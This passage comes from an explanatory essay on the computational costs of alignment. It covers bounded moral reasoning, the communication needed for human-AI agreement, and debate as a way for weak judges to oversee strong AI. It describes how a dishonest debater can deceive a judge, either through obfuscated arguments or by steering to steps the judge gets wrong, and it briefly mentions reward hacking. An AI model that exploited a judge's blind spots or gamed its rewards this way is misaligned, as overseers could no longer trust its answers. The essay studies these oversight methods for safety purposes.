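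The simulated Chloe is also only the machine's model of her. If the real Chloe keeps medical letters in that archive and would rather lose the bonus than have anyone open it, a longer simulation based on the wrong preferences will not reveal this. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that their cases do not represent the range of situations agents face, and that more work is needed to show that the extra computation caused the extra accuracy.

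### What makes a moral problem expensive

Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, attribute the cost of moral reasoning to two features of a problem. Its breadth is how many people or groups, and links between them, the machine treats separately. Its depth is how many steps ahead the machine follows the consequences. In their simplest model, with breadth b and depth H, the cost is

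$$\text{cost} = \alpha b + \beta b H^p$$

The constants α and β determine how much computation it takes to represent the situation and to reason about it, and p is at least 1. With a fixed amount of computation, a machine that considers more people therefore can't look as far ahead.

Their example is a small social network with two extremists, two moderates and a connector who links the two pairs. A moderator can sanction any of the five. A sanction reduces that person's polarisation at once, but causes resentment that spreads through the network and fades slowly. The table gives the total value of three decisions, where numbers closer to zero are better:

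| Steps considered | Sanction nobody | Sanction the extremists | Sanction the extremists and the connector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.765 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −1.304 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −1.348 | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A machine that looks two steps ahead sanctions the connector too, because this quickly stops polarisation from spreading. It doesn't account for the resentment that later reaches everyone through the connector. The loss is about 0.32 compared with the best decision, even though the machine has the correct objective for the network and an exact model of how sanctions work.

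Too little breadth can do the same damage, depending on which differences between people the machine ignores. If it treats the extremists and the connector as one group, it must sanction all three or none, however far ahead it looks. But treating the two extremists as one group and the two moderates as another loses nothing here. With α, β and p all equal to 1, looking seven steps ahead takes 88 units of computation for five people and six links, and 40 for three groups and the two links between them.

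This is the computation needed to follow the consequences of one decision, and the machine may have many decisions to compare. There are 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 ways to choose whom to sanction. If the moderator could choose again at each of ten steps, there would be 32<sup>10</sup> possible plans, or about 10<sup>15</sup>.

Kanwal and colleagues suggest that moral theories are partly ways of coping with limited computation. A rule against harming innocent people lets a machine rule out many plans without examining them. Adding up everyone's welfare lets it consider many people simply, while asking whether each person could reasonably object requires thinking more deeply about fewer people. They call these descriptions caricatures, and they chose the parameters behind the numbers in the example. Still, the example shows that two machines with the same values can reach opposite decisions because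 one looks further ahead.

### Whether a machine can tell when a rule will fail

Rules that need little computation work in ordinary cases because people designed them for those cases. They can fail in unusual cases, where a mistake may do the most harm, but Levine and colleagues argue, in effect, that the machine can recognise such cases and use more computation on them.

Suppose 5% of cases are unusual, and following the rule in those cases loses 100 points on average. Simulating a negotiation always finds the right answer but loses 3 points. Always following the rule then loses an average of 5 points per case, and always simulating a negotiation loses 3. A machine that simulates a negotiation only when a case looks unusual loses about 1.4, if it recognises 80% of the unusual cases and mistakes 10% of the ordinary ones for unusual.

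This calculation assumes that the machine is equally likely to miss any unusual case. Suppose instead that nine out of ten unusual cases lose 50 points and the tenth loses 550, so the average loss is still 100. If the machine recognises all the milder cases but none of the worst, it catches 90% of unusual cases but still loses about 3.2 points per case, which is worse than always negotiating. The reply therefore depends mostly on whether the machine recognises the worst cases.

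Some evidence suggests that current models do not adjust their effort to the stakes very well. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026) gave reasoning models whole exams at once, with the point value of every question visible and one budget of reasoning tokens per exam. The models failed to ration their thinking across the questions. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) describes models' response to point values in this kind of task as weak. Explicit instructions may help, since the exam instructions did not require any particular split of the budget, whereas Levine and colleagues told their models to weigh the stakes before choosing a method. But in a moral problem, the machine has no stated point values and must estimate the stakes itself, and it may do so with a wrong objective.

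A case can also look ordinary until the machine has done most of the computation. In the social network example, a direct calculation shows that sanctioning the connector stays ahead at every depth up to six steps and falls behind at seven. If a machine looked two steps ahead and checked whether a third would change its decision, it would find no change and stop too early. Russell and Wefald identified this flaw in judging each computation as if it were the last.

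In this example, though, the wrong decision's lead shrinks as the machine looks further ahead, from 0.21 at two steps to 0.15 at four and 0.04 at six. Checking for this warning sign takes little computation. A machine that detected it could keep looking further ahead until the lead settled, though it would sometimes do so needlessly. This would not help if the resentment took ten steps to appear, because it would not affect the lead before then.

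## How much communication and checking alignment takes between limited agents

A machine that can't tell whether a rule will fail, or what someone would prefer, can ask a person. But people answer slowly, and they can follow only part of what a stronger machine has worked out. Researchers have therefore tried to calculate how many messages a person and a machine must exchange before they agree on how good something is, and how much a person must check before she can trust an answer she could not have found herself.

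### Exchanging estimates

Suppose a woman and her AI assistant are considering a flat that is worth 1 to her if it is both quiet and dry, and 0 otherwise. She knows from a night visit that it is quiet, and the assistant knows from the survey that it is dry. Each gives the other condition a 50% chance of being true, so both estimate the flat's value at 0.5. When the assistant tells her its estimate, she can work out that the flat is dry, because the assistant would have said 0 if it were damp. Her estimate rises to 1, and once she announces this, the assistant's estimate rises to 1 too.

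The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two ideal reasoners who start from the same beliefs cannot disagree once their estimates are common knowledge. According to *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina et al., 2024), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson later showed that they need about 1/(ε²δ) messages to bring their estimates within ε of each other with probability 1 − δ, however many facts are involved. If ε and δ are both 0.1, that is 1,000 messages.

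Both results assume that the two start from the same beliefs, as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning does. If the woman thinks that one flat in ten in the area is damp and the assistant thinks that nine in ten are, they may disagree even after seeing the same evidence. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, drops this assumption. There are N agents, some human and some artificial, and M tasks. Each task has D possible states of the world, and an objective gives every state a value between 0 and 1. The agents take turns announcing their estimates. They agree when, for every task and every pair of agents, the two estimates are within ε of each other with probability above 1 − δ. Nayebi proves that ideal reasoners need at most this many messages:

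$$O\left(MN^2D + \frac{M^3N^7}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}\right)$$

With one task and two agents, the communication needed is of order D + 1/(ε²δ²). The first term is the communication needed to build a shared set of starting beliefs. Each agent's knowledge divides the D states into groups whose members the agent can't tell apart, and any message that surprises an agent splits one of its groups. A set of D states allows at most D − 1 splits, so the surprises must end after about D messages from each side. The second term is the communication needed to reach agreement from there.

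Twenty yes-or-no facts about a flat give D = 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million states. With ε = δ = 0.1, the two terms are 1,048,576 and 10,000. At one message every ten seconds for eight hours a day, the conversation would take about a year, or about a thousand years with thirty facts. Nayebi shows that a bound of the same order holds if the agents say only "high", "medium" or "low".

Agreement is also a weaker goal than alignment. The woman and her assistant had matching estimates before either of them spoke, and both were wrong about an ideal flat. The definition can also be met if she changes her estimate to match the assistant's. Nayebi's analysis of agents with limited computing power assumes that each agent can evaluate the objective in any state. An assistant that does not yet know what she values in a flat would have to learn that as well.

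### Whether real tasks are that hard

The year-long conversation is an upper bound, the most that one method could need. To show that the cost is unavoidable, Nayebi also proves lower bounds. The one that applies to every possible method is that, in the worst case, the agents must exchange on the order of

$$MN^2\log(1/\varepsilon) \text{ bits}$$

For one flat and two agents, this comes to only a handful of bits, so it does not show that a single task requires much communication. It matters more with many objectives and agents. For 1,000 separate objectives and 100 agents, it is about 33 million bits. Nayebi concludes that nobody can encode all human values in a machine, and that people will have to agree on a short list.

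This conclusion seems too strong for actual values. The work required grows only in proportion to the number of objectives, so it becomes hopeless only if that number is astronomical, for example if every state of the world needs its own objective. In the worst case, knowing one objective also tells you nothing about the others, but people's wants are usually related. Miriam, for example, wanted a flu shot because she wanted to stay healthy. And the N² comes from requiring every pair of agents to agree, but the woman's assistant doesn't need to agree with a stranger's assistant about her flat.

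Another lower bound does grow with the number of states, D. For one task and two agents, it is of order Dν + log(1/ε) bits, where ν measures how far apart the agents' starting beliefs are. With a million states and ν = 0.1, that is about 100,000 bits. The bound applies only to methods that build shared starting beliefs in a particular way and in which no single bit changes the odds between two states by more than a fixed factor. Nayebi defends this restriction by arguing that real agents change their minds gradually.

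The restriction rules out the plain statement "the flat is dry". An honest speaker would never say it about a damp flat, so it changes the odds without limit. If the woman and her assistant know all twenty facts between them, they can share them all in about 20 bits.

Two agents may still disagree about facts that neither knows. Twenty yes-or-no facts can combine in about a million ways, so describing arbitrary beliefs about them takes about a million numbers. If the facts are independent, it takes only 20. Allowing every pair of facts to be linked adds another 190, which is still manageable. Real tasks mostly have this kind of structure, since otherwise people could not learn them either. The exceptions are worrying because a disaster might depend on an odd combination of five facts that nobody thought to discuss.

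### Agents who cannot compute what a message implies

Ideal reasoners know immediately what a message reveals about the speaker's knowledge, but limited ones have to estimate it. In Nayebi's method, they do this by sampling. The woman interprets the assistant's "0.5" by imagining many surveys it might have read and working out what it would have said after each. To interpret its next message, she must also imagine how it would have interpreted her reply in each case, so the number of samples multiplies with each message. With ε = 0.1, the method needs at least 400 samples per step. Three messages take roughly 400³, or 64 million, samples, and ten take about 10<sup>26</sup>.

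Since the number of messages can grow with D, the computing time can grow exponentially with D. Nayebi's bound covers agents whose messages contain a little random noise. Even for two agents who share their starting beliefs, have one task, and need only ε = δ = 0.5, the bound on samples and evaluations is a number with about 19 trillion digits.

This is an upper bound for one method, not a forecast. It includes the work of making the conversation statistically hard to distinguish from one between ideal reasoners. Two parties choosing a flat don't need that, and people reach such agreements without simulating each other's simulations.

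Nayebi also proves that methods of this kind cannot avoid some of this work. If two agents' beliefs differ only about a state with a one in a million chance, they will need about a million samples to find the difference. The number of samples needed becomes exponential when the state has a chance of about e<sup>−D</sup>. With a million states, that chance is a decimal point followed by some 434,000 zeros. A state that rare could not noticeably change anyone's estimate on a scale from 0 to 1. The one in a million case is more relevant to safety. Nayebi describes reward hacking, in which a machine scores well without doing what people want, as "globally inevitable" because sampling will miss rare, harmful states. The theorem shows only that testers will miss them. But a machine that searches hard for high scores may well find them, as the one that compared thousands of funds found the frauds.

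The paper suggests several ways to reduce the cost:

- People can settle on a few objectives. Nayebi proposes starting with those that keep a machine willing to accept correction.
- Testers can concentrate on the states where mistakes would be dangerous.
- Designers can exploit the structure of a task, as with the independent facts about the flat.
- The agents can agree on what to do without agreeing on how good it is. If the woman puts the flat's value at 0.9 and the assistant puts it at 0.6, and both would take any flat above 0.5, they have nothing left to discuss.

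Collina and colleagues replace the assumption of ideal reasoning with conditions based on calibration, which means, for example, that about 70% of the claims to which an agent gives a 70% probability turn out to be true. Under these conditions, agents who tell each other only which action they favour reach agreement in about 1/(εδ) rounds, or 100 for ε = δ = 0.1, however many dimensions their beliefs have. Together, the results suggest that agreement takes a lot of communication when a task has no structure that the agents can use, and often much less when it does.

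### Why a weak judge can check a strong machine

Agreement requires the person to form her own estimate, which she may be unable to do if the question is about a million lines of code. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, propose that two AI systems argue opposite sides in short statements while a person, who doesn't have to solve the problem herself, judges which system was more truthful and useful.

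Their theoretical result compares the questions a judge can settle with and without debaters. Suppose she has polynomial time, meaning the number of steps she can take grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. If a single machine gives her an answer, she can settle questions in the class NP, where a correct "yes" has a proof short enough for her to check. A completed sudoku is a proof of this kind. With two debaters who play perfectly, she can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer could answer with a polynomial amount of memory and no time limit. Computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

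A chess problem shows where the extra power comes from. Suppose the question is whether White can force a win within the next 20 turns. With 30 legal moves per turn, the game has about 3.5 × 10<sup>29</sup> possible continuations, too many for any judge to examine. But if one debater plays White and the other plays Black, the judge needs to look only at the game they play. If White can force a win, a perfect White debater will win whatever Black does.

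The same idea works for long calculations. Suppose Alice claims that a company's million invoices add up to a certain sum, and writes down the running total after each one. If her final figure is wrong, at least one running total does not follow from the previous one. Bob points to one such total, and the judge checks a single addition.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how little the judge must read. If a calculation consists of m simple logical steps, she reads Bob's pointer, which takes log<sub>2</sub> m bits, and then the output and two inputs of the step he disputes:

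$$\text{bits read} \leq \log_2 m + 3$$

This is 23 bits for a million steps and 33 for a billion. She can provably settle essentially everything in PSPACE by reading a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. If the answer depends on every part of the question, she needs at least that many. The count doesn't include how hard the bits are to understand.

These guarantees assume that the honest debater can always find the best reply. Bob has to know which running total is wrong and want to expose it. The judge also has to be right about the disputed step. If Alice's total is correct, a dishonest Bob can win only by pointing to a step that the judge will get wrong. If the judge errs on 1% of steps overall but on half of those that involve foreign currency, Bob will choose a currency conversion, and the judge will be right 50% of the time instead of 99%. So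 the limited attention that made annotators miss subtle errors remains a problem even when they check only one step.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Real debaters have limited computing power, and a dishonest one can exploit this. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a number x that is the product of two enormous primes. Both debaters can quickly show that x is not prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time.

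Alice claims that x is prime anyway. She divides the possible factors up to √x into ten ranges and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these claims is false, but he would have to factor x to find out which. If he guesses, Alice divides the range he chose into ten smaller ones. After 20 rounds, he has a 1 in 10<sup>20</sup> chance of still being in a range that contains a factor. The judge sees Alice defend every claim that Bob challenges and decides in her favor. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem, and it arose on its own in earlier experiments with debate.

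One response is to make the debaters write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) prove in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that an honest debater can then win with a reasonable amount of computing, while the judge makes only a fixed number of judgements, however long the calculation is. The method suits the invoices, since Alice wrote down every running total, and it would suit a program that came with a full explanation of every line. But it requires a record that a person with enough time could verify in full, and a very capable machine may reach correct conclusions for which no such record of reasonable length exists. The theorems allow the judge to make some random errors, but systematic errors remain an open problem.

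In the 2025 paper, Alice can divide up the problem without writing everything out. Bob no longer has to find her flaw, only to give a probability for each of her claims. Alice then chooses a claim where she thinks his probability is too high or too low, and they repeat this until they reach a claim small enough for the judge. The further off Bob was, the more Alice earns. In the prime number example, Bob gives each range a 10% chance of containing the factor. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she will probably choose a range without one, and Bob will be off by only 0.1. If she divides that range into ten as well, he will probably be off by about 0.01. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find good enough probabilities with somewhat more computing than Alice uses.

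The price is that an honest Alice can lose if her argument is delicate. The guarantee for honest arguments needs a property called ρ-stability. If each supporting claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρε of being wrong. Here are three arguments in which each claim has a 1% chance of being wrong:

| Argument | ρ | Highest chance that the conclusion is wrong |
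|---|---|---|
| Two thirds of studies say that a drug works, and a majority is needed | 4 | 4% |
| Ten steps, all of them needed | 10 | 10% |
| 50 of 99 studies say that a drug works, and a majority is needed | 50 | 50% |

ρ is 4 because overturning the majority would require a quarter of the favourable studies, or a sixth of all the studies, to be wrong. If each favourable study had a one in four chance of being wrong, their errors could be correlated in a way that always reversed the result.

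Some true conclusions may have only delicate arguments for them, and this kind of debate will reject those conclusions. That is a sensible way to err when people's judgements are imprecise, but a machine may then be unable to convince people of something true that matters to them. The method also takes a lot of computing. The bound on Bob's computing contains the factor 2<sup>3q</sup>, where q is the number of claims Alice makes at each stage, so the factor is 512 with three claims and about a billion with ten. An early version of the main theorem contained an error, which the July 2026 version corrects by changing the definition of stability.

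### The price of each extra layer

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler method for the same kinds of problems. Alice says which of her supporting claims are true. Bob then either shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or picks one claim to examine further.

If Alice says that two thirds of the papers in a field support her, when in truth no majority does, she must be lying about at least a sixth of all the papers. If Bob picks one at random from the two thirds, he has at least a one in four chance of hitting a lie. In general his chance is at least 1/ρ, or 1/ρ<sup>d</sup> if the debate goes down d layers. With ρ = 4 and five layers, his chance of catching her in a single debate is at least 1 in 1,024. To catch her with 99% probability, he may need about 4,700 debates, each of which ends with a person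 judging one small claim. This is a lot of work for one question, but much less than checking the full argument, which would contain about 9.5 billion claims at the bottom layer if every claim rested on 99 others.

The earlier method guaranteed only that an honest Bob would do well on average over many questions, using a strategy tailored to Alice's. Under the new method, honesty is the best strategy for both debaters on every question, whatever the other does. That should make it easier to train AI systems through debate.

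Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do substantially better than ρ<sup>d</sup> if it treats human judgement as a black box, using people's answers but no information about how they reach them. If even the best way of breaking a question down had ρ = 50 at each of five layers, such a method would need on the order of 300 million queries. To reduce that number, researchers would have to use some knowledge of how people judge, such as which kinds of questions they tend to answer alike. So models of human limits could help with checking machines as well as with inferring what people want.

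### Debates with real judges

Irving and colleagues ran the first test of debate with a weak computer program as the judge. It had to recognise handwritten digits from a few pixels of each image, and the debaters chose which pixels to reveal. With six pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%, and with four, from 48.2% to 85.2%. The debaters could not misrepresent the pixels they revealed, but in a debate conducted in words, a debater can misquote a source or misdescribe a proof.

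The largest recent study of human judges is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), with 507 participants in five experiments. The debates were about ten scientific and technological discoveries that take expertise to judge. Participants reported their beliefs beforehand so that the effect of the debate could be separated from what they already knew. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), and less confident people gained more. Judges were still wrong more than four times in ten, far from the results in the theorems.

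Accuracy on related topics also rose, from 50.6% to 58.4%. The researchers report this as a carry-over of the benefit, but with a p-value of 1.0 the rise is no evidence of one. They ran more than 40 further experiments with weaker AI models as judges, and the results ranged from significant improvements to declines.

Debate may help a judge by giving her information or by helping her reason. In several earlier experiments, the judge could not see the passage that a question was about, so a debater could help just by quoting from it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) instead used problems whose answers researchers can verify. It compared how accurately a weaker judge told right answers from wrong ones after a debate, after hearing from one adviser, and after seeing only the answer, and found that debate helps. Since some of the weak AI judges in the other study did worse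 after a debate, a developer who wants to replace slow human judges with a cheap model should first test that model on questions with known answers.
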